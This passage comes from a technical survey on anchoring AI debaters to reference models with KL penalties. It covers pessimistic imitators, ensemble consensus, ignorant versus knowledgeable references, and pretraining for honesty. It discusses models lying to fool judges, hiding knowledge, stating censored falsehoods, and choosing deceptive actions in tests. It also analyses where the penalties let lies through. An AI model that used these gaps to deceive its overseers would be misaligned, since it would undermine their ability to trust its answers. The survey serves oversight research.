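The result bears on the theorem because this behaviour is probably very rare among people. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference shows it once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but was more than 10 nats from the people being imitated. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured how often real teachers do this.

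The experiment tests only part of the argument. The theorem's dangerous policy is simple because "get the most reward" is a short instruction, whereas silence in the experiment is simple in itself and happens to earn reward. The experiment also does not test lying, since a silent teacher asserts nothing false. Its reference model was not fine-tuned on honest demonstrations, and there was no opponent to object. Lies that persuade a judge may have to be specific to the question, in which case they would not become likely under the reference model after a few replies, as silence did.

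The results also don't show how a current model would behave. Mixtral is much weaker than the models of 2026, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both it and their training were too weak to show the full failure they predict. A stronger reference might assign a lower probability to a silent teacher from the start. It might also start predicting the new pattern sooner, which would reduce the penalty for continuing it.

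A more direct test would use an honest model as the demonstrator. Researchers could fine-tune a second model on its answers, anchor a debater to this imitator, and calculate the debater's divergence from both the imitator and the demonstrator. They could look up the demonstrator's probability of giving an answer instead of guessing it.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed for a different purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its candidate models of the demonstrator. The pessimistic imitator considers only the plausible candidates and gives each answer the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability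 the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

An invented example with three plausible candidates shows the effect:

| Question | Answer | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | True | 99% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Familiar | False | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| New | Yes | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| New | No | 10% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The imitator never gives the false answer to the familiar question, because one plausible candidate never does, and it asks for help 3% of the time. The candidates disagree on the new question, so the imitator asks for help 80% of the time.

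This repairs the problem with the triangle inequality. If the true demonstrator $\tau$ is among the plausible candidates, the pessimistic imitator $\pi_{\text{pess}}$ never gives an answer a higher probability than she does. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only increase the divergence from it, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pess}})\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Such a policy never does anything she would never do. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

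The guarantee depends on which candidates count as plausible. The imitator ranks its candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha=0.05$ and weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, it keeps the first three. If the true demonstrator starts with weight $w$, she stays among the plausible candidates forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. A smaller $\alpha$ is therefore safer, but it keeps more candidates, so they disagree more and the imitator asks for help more often.

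To illustrate how often an imitator might ask for help, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda invented a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Most steps required no recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

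Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem guarantees much less. It states that the cubed probabilities of asking for help at each step, summed over all time, have a finite expected total, so the imitator must ask less and less often. But the bound on this total grows with the cube of $1/\alpha$, and in the restaurant example it exceeds $10^{50}$, assuming equal starting weights. Whether asking becomes rare soon enough in practice therefore depends on the problem. They call the dependence on the starting weight a weakness of their approach.

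They also acknowledge that the main assumption is often unrealistic, because no computer model matches a human demonstrator exactly. If every candidate makes the same mistake about her, taking the lowest probability does not remove it.

Asking for help becomes a greater burden as answers get longer. An imitator with a 99% chance of continuing without help at each token has only a 0.7% chance of finishing a 500-token answer without help. Asking also helps only if the demonstrator has something to add. If nobody can answer the question, she can honestly say only that she doesn't know.

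Nobody has a practical algorithm for the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model. Keeping track of every plausible model of the demonstrator takes far too much computation, and ordinary fine-tuning produces only one. Cohen and colleagues therefore did not test their proposal experimentally in their 2024 paper, and hoped for a major industry effort to build such an imitator.

### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

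*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) later extended the theory of asking for help. It gives a method for agents that can make mistakes they cannot undo. The number of questions the agent asks its mentor and its total shortfall from the mentor's performance both grow more slowly than time, so the per-step average of each approaches zero.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build the pessimism into the agent's expectations about reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of $-L$ is possible, for some very large $L$. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, anything new seems to risk a huge loss. When its expected future reward falls to $-1$ or below, a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that with a large enough $L$, the agent never brings about a given simple event while seeking reward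 itself before a mentor has done so.

Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles both the required $L$ and Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on how often the agent must hand over control for safety. Nobody knows how long a program for recognising a lie would have to be. The agent also avoids new things that are good, and neither it nor the ideal imitator can be computed exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments.

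*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic, so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar answers. A policy trained on this reward did better without a KL penalty than with one. An oversight game would need a judge that is similarly sceptical of the arguments that fool it, which is hard to achieve when nobody knows which arguments those are.

Ensembles, which combine several models, are the most practical substitute for the full set of candidates. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine $k$ models, hoping that at least $s$ are safe. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models give that answer, divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections, it abstains. When $s$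 is 1, the numerator is the lowest probability, as in the pessimistic imitator.

The chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the safest $s$ models, even if nobody knows which models those are. If the two most honest of three models lie 0.1% of the time and $R$ is 4, the combined system lies at most 0.4% of the time.

In a small test, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned one of these pictures. It abstained 37% of the time when it had one attempt and never when it had four. But the two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they agreed perfectly, and the researchers designed the third to be easy to catch. Separately trained language models may agree very little on long answers, even when all of them are harmless, and the algorithm would then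 nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation.

Two related methods are designed to return answers more often. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also requires the system to keep some chance of eventually giving a usable answer, even a risky one. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) covers a family of ensembles, one of which takes the lowest probability any model gives each output and rescales these probabilities to add up to one. Rescaling removes the option of asking for help and weakens the guarantee. If the lowest probabilities add up to $Z$, a policy can be $\ln(1/Z)$ nats further from the demonstrator than from the rescaled reference. That is 0.7 nats if $Z$ is one half and 13.8 nats if $Z$ is one in a million.

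These methods mostly control which answers a system gives, whereas anchoring needs a reference for training. An ensemble would be simpler to use as a reference in one respect, because nobody has to sample answers from it. A developer could sample an answer from the trained model, compute its probability under each reference, and base the penalty on the lowest. The resulting divergence is at least as large as that from any single member. If four references each tell a particular lie 1% of the time and a fifth tells it once in 100,000 answers, a model that always tells the lie has a divergence of at least 11.5 nats, compared with 4.6 if one of the first four were the only reference.

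Using the lowest probability that any of several reference models assigns to an answer works only if the models make different mistakes. Five copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on similar demonstrations, will probably share many mistakes. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend ensembles where a failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover all the important possibilities. The lowest probability also penalises true answers that any one member rarely gives, so adding an honest but ignorant model could suppress true answers that the other members give.

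## Ignorant but honest references against knowledgeable ones of uncertain honesty

Small, old and narrowly trained models are appealing references because they can't hide answers they don't have, and developers can check most of what they have learned. However, they can't answer the questions that oversight games are for. A frontier model may have the answers, but it may also have learned to give different ones.

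The reference is usually the model that training started from, so it contains roughly the same knowledge as the trained model. Anchoring to an ignorant model means using a separate, weaker model as the reference and penalising the stronger one for moving away from it.

### Ignorance and honesty in existing models

Some researchers now build ignorant models on purpose. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained only on English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on questions testing knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes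 a smaller model whose knowledge stops in 1913.

A model like talkie was trained on no chatbot transcripts and few stories about scheming computers, so it should have fewer bad AI characters to imitate. But some later text got through the filter, and talkie has a little knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. The conversational version was also trained partly on ratings from a modern Claude model, which brings back the approval training that using an old model was supposed to avoid. Talkie also imitates the people of 1930, some of whom lied or were superstitious. Levine and colleagues report no test of its honesty.

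There is some evidence that more knowledgeable models are less honest. Among the 27 models compared in *The MASK Benchmark*, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores when a prompt gave them a reason to lie (−0.60). Part of the difference in honesty may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent belief about a question cannot lie about it and keeps its full honesty score. Design also matters a great deal. Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, lied in 28% of cases, while Grok 2 lied in 63%. A developer therefore can't assume that a knowledgeable model is honest, though it can be.

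Qwen3 models may be an example of a knowledgeable but dishonest reference. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked them 90 questions on subjects that Chinese developers train models to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often stated falsehoods but occasionally answered correctly, so they apparently had the facts. Several methods made them more truthful, but none removed every false answer.

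### One hard question

Suppose the question is which enzyme a new compound blocks. The correct answer is enzyme A, but enzyme B is tempting because similar compounds block it.

An ignorant reference assigns 99.8% probability to "I don't know" and 0.1% each to A and B. A model that always outputs A has a divergence of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, from this reference, and so does one that always outputs B. Because the penalty is the same for both, training favours whichever answer earns more reward, which will be B if B is easier to argue for.

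Now take a knowledgeable, honest reference that names A 90% of the time, B 0.1% of the time, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. It gives the truth 900 times as often as the falsehood. For B to become more common than A, it must earn extra reward of more than

$$\beta\ln\frac{0.9}{0.001}=\beta\ln 900\approx 6.8\,\beta.$$

At a penalty strength of 0.1, this is 0.68. If the judge votes eight times, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, B would need six more votes than A.

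The same reference doesn't help in this way if it reproduces a human error. Suppose most biochemists wrongly expect compounds of this family to block B, when the true answer is A, and the reference outputs B 90% of the time and A 0.1% of the time. A then needs 0.68 more reward than B just to become equally common. A judge who has read the same biochemists is unlikely to give A that much more reward.

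The reference might believe the error, or it might know it is an error and still repeat what its evaluators accepted, as in Friedl and colleagues' theorem on learnable mistakes. The difference matters for whether the reference is honest, but the KL penalty is the same in both cases.

To see the results after training, suppose the judge gives "I don't know" a reward of 0, A a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of 0.75:

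| Reference | Penalty strength | Names A (true) | Names B (false) | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0.1 | 5% | 61% | 34% |
| Knowledgeable and honest | 0.1 | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Knowledgeable, shares the error | 0.1 | 0.01% | 99.98% | 0.01% |
| Ignorant | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| Knowledgeable and honest | 0.5 | 95.9% | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Knowledgeable, shares the error | 0.5 | 0.1% | 97.5% | 2.4% |

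The ignorant reference usually leads to a false answer with the weaker penalty. It is safe with the stronger penalty, but the trained model then almost never answers.

The table also shows how reliable a knowledgeable reference must be to be the better choice. Suppose a developer wants as few false answers as possible and thinks the knowledgeable reference either names A or shares the error, as in the table. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the knowledgeable reference is better if it has more than a 39% chance of being right and honest on this question. At 0.5, that chance must be above 99.7%, because the ignorant reference then produces so few false answers. A developer who mainly wants true answers would choose the knowledgeable reference even if the chance were much lower.

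An ignorant reference probably gives the true answer a lower probability than the false one, not the same probability. Real answers come with explanations, and explaining the truth may require terms or ideas that were absent from the reference's training data. If a correct argument contains one technical phrase that is 1,000 times less likely under the reference than the familiar phrase in the false argument, the penalty on the true answer is 6.9 nats larger, so anchoring to an ignorant reference can favour falsehoods that sound ordinary.

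### Experiments with earlier or narrower references

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that researchers have rarely asked which model should be the reference. Most experiments anchor to an earlier version of the same model, and few compare references with different amounts of knowledge.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, came closest to testing an ignorant reference. They trained a small GPT-2 model (85 million parameters) to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. They then rewarded it for adding eight-digit numbers correctly, with a penalty for moving away from the seven-digit model. Most of the working is the same for longer numbers, but at a few points the model has to do something new, and there the seven-digit model tends to treat the number as shorter than it is.

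With the usual penalty, the model's chance of getting these points right often fell back towards its starting level. Vassoyan and colleagues then multiplied the penalty at each character by a measure of how certain the reference was:

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference's prediction, which is high when the reference spreads its probability over many options. $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible entropy, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls. This weighting weakened the penalty where the reference was unsure, and the model learned eight-digit addition much better.

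This is good evidence that an ignorant reference can keep a model from correct answers, and that a developer can selectively loosen the reference's hold. But this experiment based the reward on the correct sum, so there was no judge to fool. In a debate, the same change would also free the model to lie wherever the reference is unsure. Vassoyan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not deal with an overconfident reference.

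*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar aim for image-and-text models. It varies the penalty with the model's uncertainty to recover "forgotten correct tokens", which are valuable but very unlikely under the reference. However, a training method can identify such tokens only by their estimated value, and in an oversight game a convincing lie also has a high value.

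Some developers drop the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four studies from 2025 that got better performance without one. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) agrees that a fixed reference can keep a model from reaching the best policy, but advises against training without any constraint. None of this work compares an ignorant but honest reference with a knowledgeable one of uncertain honesty in a debate, so the case for either still depends mainly on the arithmetic.

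### Anchoring how claims are made

An ignorant model can still quote accurately, admit uncertainty and show its working. A developer might want to preserve these habits while letting the trained model make claims that the reference would never make.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) offers a way to build such a reference. It combines what a large model learned in pretraining with what a small model learned in fine-tuning. Applied to honesty, the combination is

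$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{small, honest}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The fraction measures how much honesty training changed the small model's probability of giving an answer. The large pretrained model supplies the knowledge. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) also works towards making fine-tuning reusable across pretrained models.

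However, honest behaviour depends on what a model knows. For the enzyme question, suppose the large pretrained model names A 50% of the time, names B 10% of the time and otherwise says it doesn't know. The small model originally guessed A and B 20% of the time each, but honesty training taught it to stop guessing, so it now names each 0.1% of the time. The combined reference names A 0.4% of the time, names B 0.07% of the time and says "I don't know" 99.5% of the time. It still prefers A to B by five to one, as the large model did, but it has copied the small model's honest "I don't know", which is false coming from a model that knows the answer.

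Another option is to apply the penalty only to prompts that test behaviour. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this for safety by keeping a model close to its original, well-behaved version on a separate set of alignment prompts while it learns a new task from other data. A developer could anchor a debater on questions about its sources, confidence and the accuracy of its quotations, without applying the penalty to its answers to research questions.

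This relies on good behaviour spreading from the anchored prompts to the others, which may not happen. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes work by Soligo and colleagues in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a small amount of training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. Rewarding a debater on hard questions without a penalty is the same kind of training.

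A developer could instead keep the penalty everywhere but vary its strength. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) strengthens it when a "safety critic" predicts harm. An honesty critic would have to detect lies on questions whose answers nobody knows. It might catch an invented quotation, which a program can compare with the source, but probably not a false claim about an enzyme.

### Letting the reference read the evidence

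An ignorant reference may become useful when the prompt contains the information it lacks. Suppose the prompt includes a laboratory report on the compound, and the reference now gives the true answer, A, half the time and the false answer, B, 1% of the time. B then needs extra reward of $\beta\ln 50$, or about $3.9\beta$, to become more common than A. The reference gets the relevant fact from the report without gaining a frontier model's possible reasons to hide it.

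But the reference model must be able to understand the report. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few computer programs and asked them to write new ones. The models managed only one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best-known success, a model called talkie turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Such a model could hardly follow a modern toxicology study.

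Letting the reference read the opponent's argument is riskier, because a debater wrote it to persuade. If the argument shifts the reference towards answer B, the penalty starts to favour B, and the reference becomes a second judge that may well share the first judge's weaknesses. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate, having a critic made the judge less likely to check claims, and the judge treated the critic's disagreement as testimony. An ignorant reference might do the same.

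Hiding the opponent's speech doesn't fully avoid this problem either, because a reference scores each word given everything before it, including the debater's own earlier sentences. If a debater first invents three laboratory results, the conclusion "so it blocks B" becomes very likely under the reference. The penalty then has to fall on the invented results, which an ignorant model may score as highly as real ones. It is safer for the prompt to include evidence from a source that neither debater controls.

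### Using two references

A developer who can't choose could anchor to both models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact optimum when the penalty is a weighted sum of the divergences from several references, with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i}.$$

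The product is a weighted geometric mean of the references' probabilities. With equal weights on the ignorant reference and the knowledgeable, honest one, A gets $\sqrt{0.001\times 0.9}=0.03$ and B gets $\sqrt{0.001\times 0.001}=0.001$, before rescaling. The preference for the truth falls from 900 to one to 30 to one, and B needs only $3.4\beta$ of extra reward to overtake A, instead of $6.8\beta$. If the knowledgeable reference shares the human error, its preference for B also falls to 30 to one. Adding the ignorant model therefore halves, in nats, both the protection from an honest reference and the damage from one that shares the error, and it doesn't help a developer find out which kind of reference they have.

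In this arrangement, an answer must have some probability under every reference, so a single model that gives the truth zero probability rules it out. Reversing the order of the models in each divergence combines the references as an ordinary average instead, so an answer needs some probability under only one of them. The ignorant model then can't rule out the truth, but it also can't rule out a lie from the knowledgeable one.

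Methods that look for agreement between models have the same difficulty. Suppose three references each give a probability to enzyme A, and a developer uses the middle value. If two of the references are ignorant, the middle value is 0.001, however sure the third is. Kalai and colleagues accept that their own method may discard the best answer, and argue that this is unavoidable because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one." Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted because it seemed the most elegant design available. Years later it turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* extends the method to cases where the bad models collude, but still requires them to be a minority.

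Two knowledgeable references from different developers would make a better pair than one ignorant and one knowledgeable model, as long as they made different mistakes. But as Levine and colleagues observe, modern models are all closely related because they learned directly or indirectly from the web.

### Splitting the question into steps

Debate was meant to let a weak judge settle a question by looking at one small part of it. The same idea could help a weak reference. A model that can't identify which enzyme a compound blocks may still detect that a step in the argument contradicts the step before it.

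Suppose an argument for A has ten steps. At each step, the ignorant reference gives the correct continuation 90% of the time and a particular false one 1% of the time. The fully correct argument has a divergence of $10\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 1.1 nats. An argument with one false step has a divergence of about 5.6 nats, so it needs about $4.5\beta$ more reward to offset the difference. Before the split, the reference gave equal probability to the two answers.

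A dishonest debater can choose which step to falsify, though. If the reference is evenly divided on even one of the ten, the penalty for a lie there is no larger than for the truth, and the protection disappears. Length is also a problem. A correct argument with 100 such steps incurs a penalty of 10.5 nats, which outweighs the reward for a certain win at a penalty strength of 0.1, so a short false argument may do better.

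Theorists have tried to limit how much a dishonest debater can gain from complicated arguments. In work that Elasky and colleagues summarise, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in 2023 where the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. Their later prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments. These results concern what a judge can conclude, and nobody has shown that an ignorant reference would prefer the truth on the steps these debates produce.

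Decomposition also makes up for only some kinds of missing knowledge. It works best when the answer follows from premises that both sides accept, as in a proof or a long calculation. The similar scores of talkie and its modern twin on numeracy suggest that even an old model could check some simple steps. But if the answer depends on an observation that wasn't in the reference's training data, such as how an enzyme behaves at low temperature, splitting the argument only isolates the missing fact, which somebody still has to supply.

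### Letting the reference abstain

The ignorant reference already says "I don't know" to the enzyme question, and a developer could accept that answer. The developer would also have to reward it, because a trained model that earns nothing for abstaining will start to guess. If "I don't know" earned 0.5, the same as the true answer, the model in the first row of the table would name B about 1% of the time instead of 61%. The game would then be safe, but nearly useless because the model would name A only 0.1% of the time.

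Rewarding abstention also gives a knowledgeable debater a reason to conceal what it knows. Handing the question to a person, as the pessimistic imitator does, would not help if no person can answer it. Cohen and colleagues admit that any penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour may also limit how far a model can surpass people, and they hope only for "decently-superhuman performance".

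Excluding "I don't know" from the allowed answers is even worse, because the ignorant reference then answers A half the time and B the other half, and the developer has to rely on the judge again.

### Which reference suits which task

The best argument for an ignorant reference is that its failures are easier to predict. Developers can test it on most of what it knows, and it can't hide answers to hard questions if it doesn't know them. It may also be unable to write an elaborate lie about a subject it doesn't understand, so the trained model would incur a large penalty for diverging from the reference if it told such a lie. An ignorant reference therefore suits tasks where the prompt contains everything needed to answer, such as checking a summary against a contract. It also suits tasks where a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer, provided the penalty is strong and abstaining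 earns enough reward.

A knowledgeable reference is useful because only it can prefer the truth on questions the judge can't settle. If the answer depends on facts or patterns missing from the prompt, as with the enzyme, an ignorant reference contributes little except caution. A developer who wants answers to such questions needs a model that has them, even if it might mislead. The occasional correct answers from the censored Qwen3 models are mildly encouraging. If a reference tells the truth 5% of the time, the penalty for always telling it is 3.0 nats, compared with 6.9 for the ignorant reference, so a good judge would have less to overcome.

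For proofs, programs and long calculations, a moderately capable reference may be enough, because debaters can break the work into steps it can follow. A knowledgeable reference is hardest to justify on subjects where experts may share a mistake. It favors the accepted answer whether the experts are right or wrong, and a human judge will usually agree with it. A developer would do better in these cases to weaken the penalty and get new evidence, for instance by testing the compound.

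## Choosing pretraining data for an honest reference

A reference that prefers the truth on hard questions has to know a lot, and most of what a language model knows comes from pretraining. Developers could therefore try to make the reference honest by changing its pretraining data instead of correcting the model afterwards. They could remove false statements, label them, add text about honest AI systems, or rewrite the data so that it separates what people claim from what is true. Each option makes a different assumption about how data affects the model. For instance, removing a falsehood is supposed to stop the model from repeating it, while adding text about honest AI systems is supposed to change which kind of speaker the model imitates.

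### Removing falsehoods

A filter needs a rule for what to remove. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, describe a simple one. A program gives each sentence $x^i$ of a document $x$ a score $R(x^i)$, and the filter keeps the document if its average score is above a threshold $t$:

$$\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}R(x^i)>t.$$

The developer then trains on the remaining documents several times to make up for the lost text. Averaging hides isolated errors, so a long medical article with one dangerous mistake would easily pass.

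A program that scores sentences for truth has to know what is true, and developers turn to oversight games because they often lack such a judge. Suppose 5% of the statements people make on some subject repeat a certain falsehood, and a filter working sentence by sentence removes 90% of these along with 10% of the true ones. The falsehood's share of the remaining text is

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.1}{0.05\times 0.1+0.95\times 0.9}\approx 0.6\%.$$

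If a reference copies these proportions, a model that always repeats the falsehood diverges from it by 5.1 nats, compared with 3.0 nats without the filter. The filter helps, but at a penalty strength of 0.1, the reward gained from a lie that turns a certain loss into a certain win still offsets 10 nats of divergence.

A filter that reproduces a human mistake does harm by removing correct statements more often than wrong ones. In the earlier example, most biochemists wrongly expected a compound to block enzyme B instead of enzyme A. If 10% of the relevant statements correctly name A, and the filter removes 90% of those but only 10% of the rest, the share of correct statements falls to 1.2%.

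Filtering could also make a model gullible. If every training document is true throughout, the best way to predict the next sentence is to assume that all the earlier ones are true. Such a reference might rarely lie when it writes a speech with no earlier text to respond to, but in a debate it could accept an opponent's invented measurement and build on it. Korbak and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing all undesirable text badly damaged models' capabilities, and in which less varied data made models less robust.

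### Labelling text instead of removing it

Korbak and colleagues' preferred method, conditional training, keeps all the text. It puts a "good" mark before each sentence or line whose score reaches the threshold and a "bad" mark before the rest. The model learns to predict the marked text in the usual way, and users start it off with a "good" mark to get good text.

Korbak and colleagues tested this on models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. They ran separate experiments on offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. A classifier's estimate of the probability that the model's text was toxic averaged 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with the marks. Marking the text from the start also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on marked text. They mention falsehoods as a motive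 for the method, but none of the three experiments tested it on them. Recognising a falsehood takes knowledge of the world as well as the sentence itself, which is usually enough to recognise an insult.

Bayes' rule shows what a model that has learned the marks perfectly would do:

$$\pi(y\mid x,\text{good})=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\Pr(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{\Pr(\text{good}\mid x)}.$$

If the scoring program marks 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones as good, the falsehood in the earlier example falls from 5% to 0.6%, the same as with sentence-by-sentence filtering. Unlike filtering, marking still lets the model train on the bad text, including true sentences that follow false ones, so it can learn how a careful writer responds to a lie.

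To anchor to such a model, a developer would put the "good" mark in the reference's prompt, where the trained model cannot change it. One mark at the start may not be enough. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same experiments, suggests that some of these models' apparent loss of capability comes from their unfamiliarity with text without marks. When the reference scores a speech, the developer should probably insert a "good" mark before every sentence.

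Even then, the marks have limited effect when the reference is simulating a liar. Once the earlier sentences establish that the speaker always lies, every likely continuation is false, and the "good" mark favours the falsehoods that the scoring program fails to detect. Those may well be the ones that fool a judge.

A developer can label a text by its source, such as a chemistry journal from 1998, without knowing whether the text is correct. But prompting with the journal's label has the same drawback as prompting for a careful expert, because the model predicts only what the journal would print, which may be false.

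### Text about how AI systems behave

Other researchers have changed the text about AI in a model's training data. They hypothesize that a model prompted to act as an AI assistant behaves as its training data leads it to expect AI systems to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in *midtraining*, a final stage of pretraining on more carefully selected data.

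One of the four models was pretrained on ordinary data. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, replacing about 9% of the data. The other two were pretrained on ordinary data plus a small share (about 1%) of invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

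The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios involving deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. The invented documents covered similar situations to the first group of questions but were not written for the second:

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, first group | Bad choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
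| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents the AI system considers the bad action and rejects it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained few such choices. The difference also lasted through fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the fine-tuned model trained on the good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary data. Adding the examples lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

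A developer can use this method without restarting pretraining. After fine-tuning, a model trained on 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining made bad choices 15.2% of the time, nearly as low as the 13.2% for a model trained on good examples throughout.

These effects are large, but the test is very different from a debate. The models chose between two described actions, and a model can correctly choose the honest action for an AI assistant without being honest itself. The model may also repeat human falsehoods that have nothing to do with AI. Tice and colleagues found no protection against emergent misalignment, so a few bad demonstrations could still make a reference trained this way dishonest.

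OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging test with a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples and another on the same amount of bad examples, and gave a third neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

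On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. The gaps mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. The models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on real ChatGPT conversations that the researchers selected because they tended to draw out deception. On a test of concern for people's well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that reading about bad behaviour of either kind may make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later.

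This is the better evidence of how a capable reference would behave after ordinary training. It applies less to a reference taken straight from midtraining, because reinforcement learning changed the scores on most of these tests more than the documents did.

### Using midtraining to choose between two rules

A model fine-tuned on correct answers may have learned to report the truth or to report what its evaluator would accept. Midtraining might settle which by making one of these rules more natural for the model before it sees any demonstrations. Li and others (2026) proposed a related approach, model spec midtraining, and showed that it could help a model behave well in ways that its fine-tuning data did not cover.

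Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with an invented trading world where a model decides which ship to send on a voyage, either by following a charter of seven rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples where both motives lead to the same choice, just as truth and approval lead to the same answer on easy questions.

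When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So midtraining determined which of two equally good rules the model learned.

But the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that clearly favoured profit, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. If honesty works the same way, a small share of demonstrations that reward a popular mistake could undo much of the effect of midtraining. Asking the model about its principles would not reveal the change.

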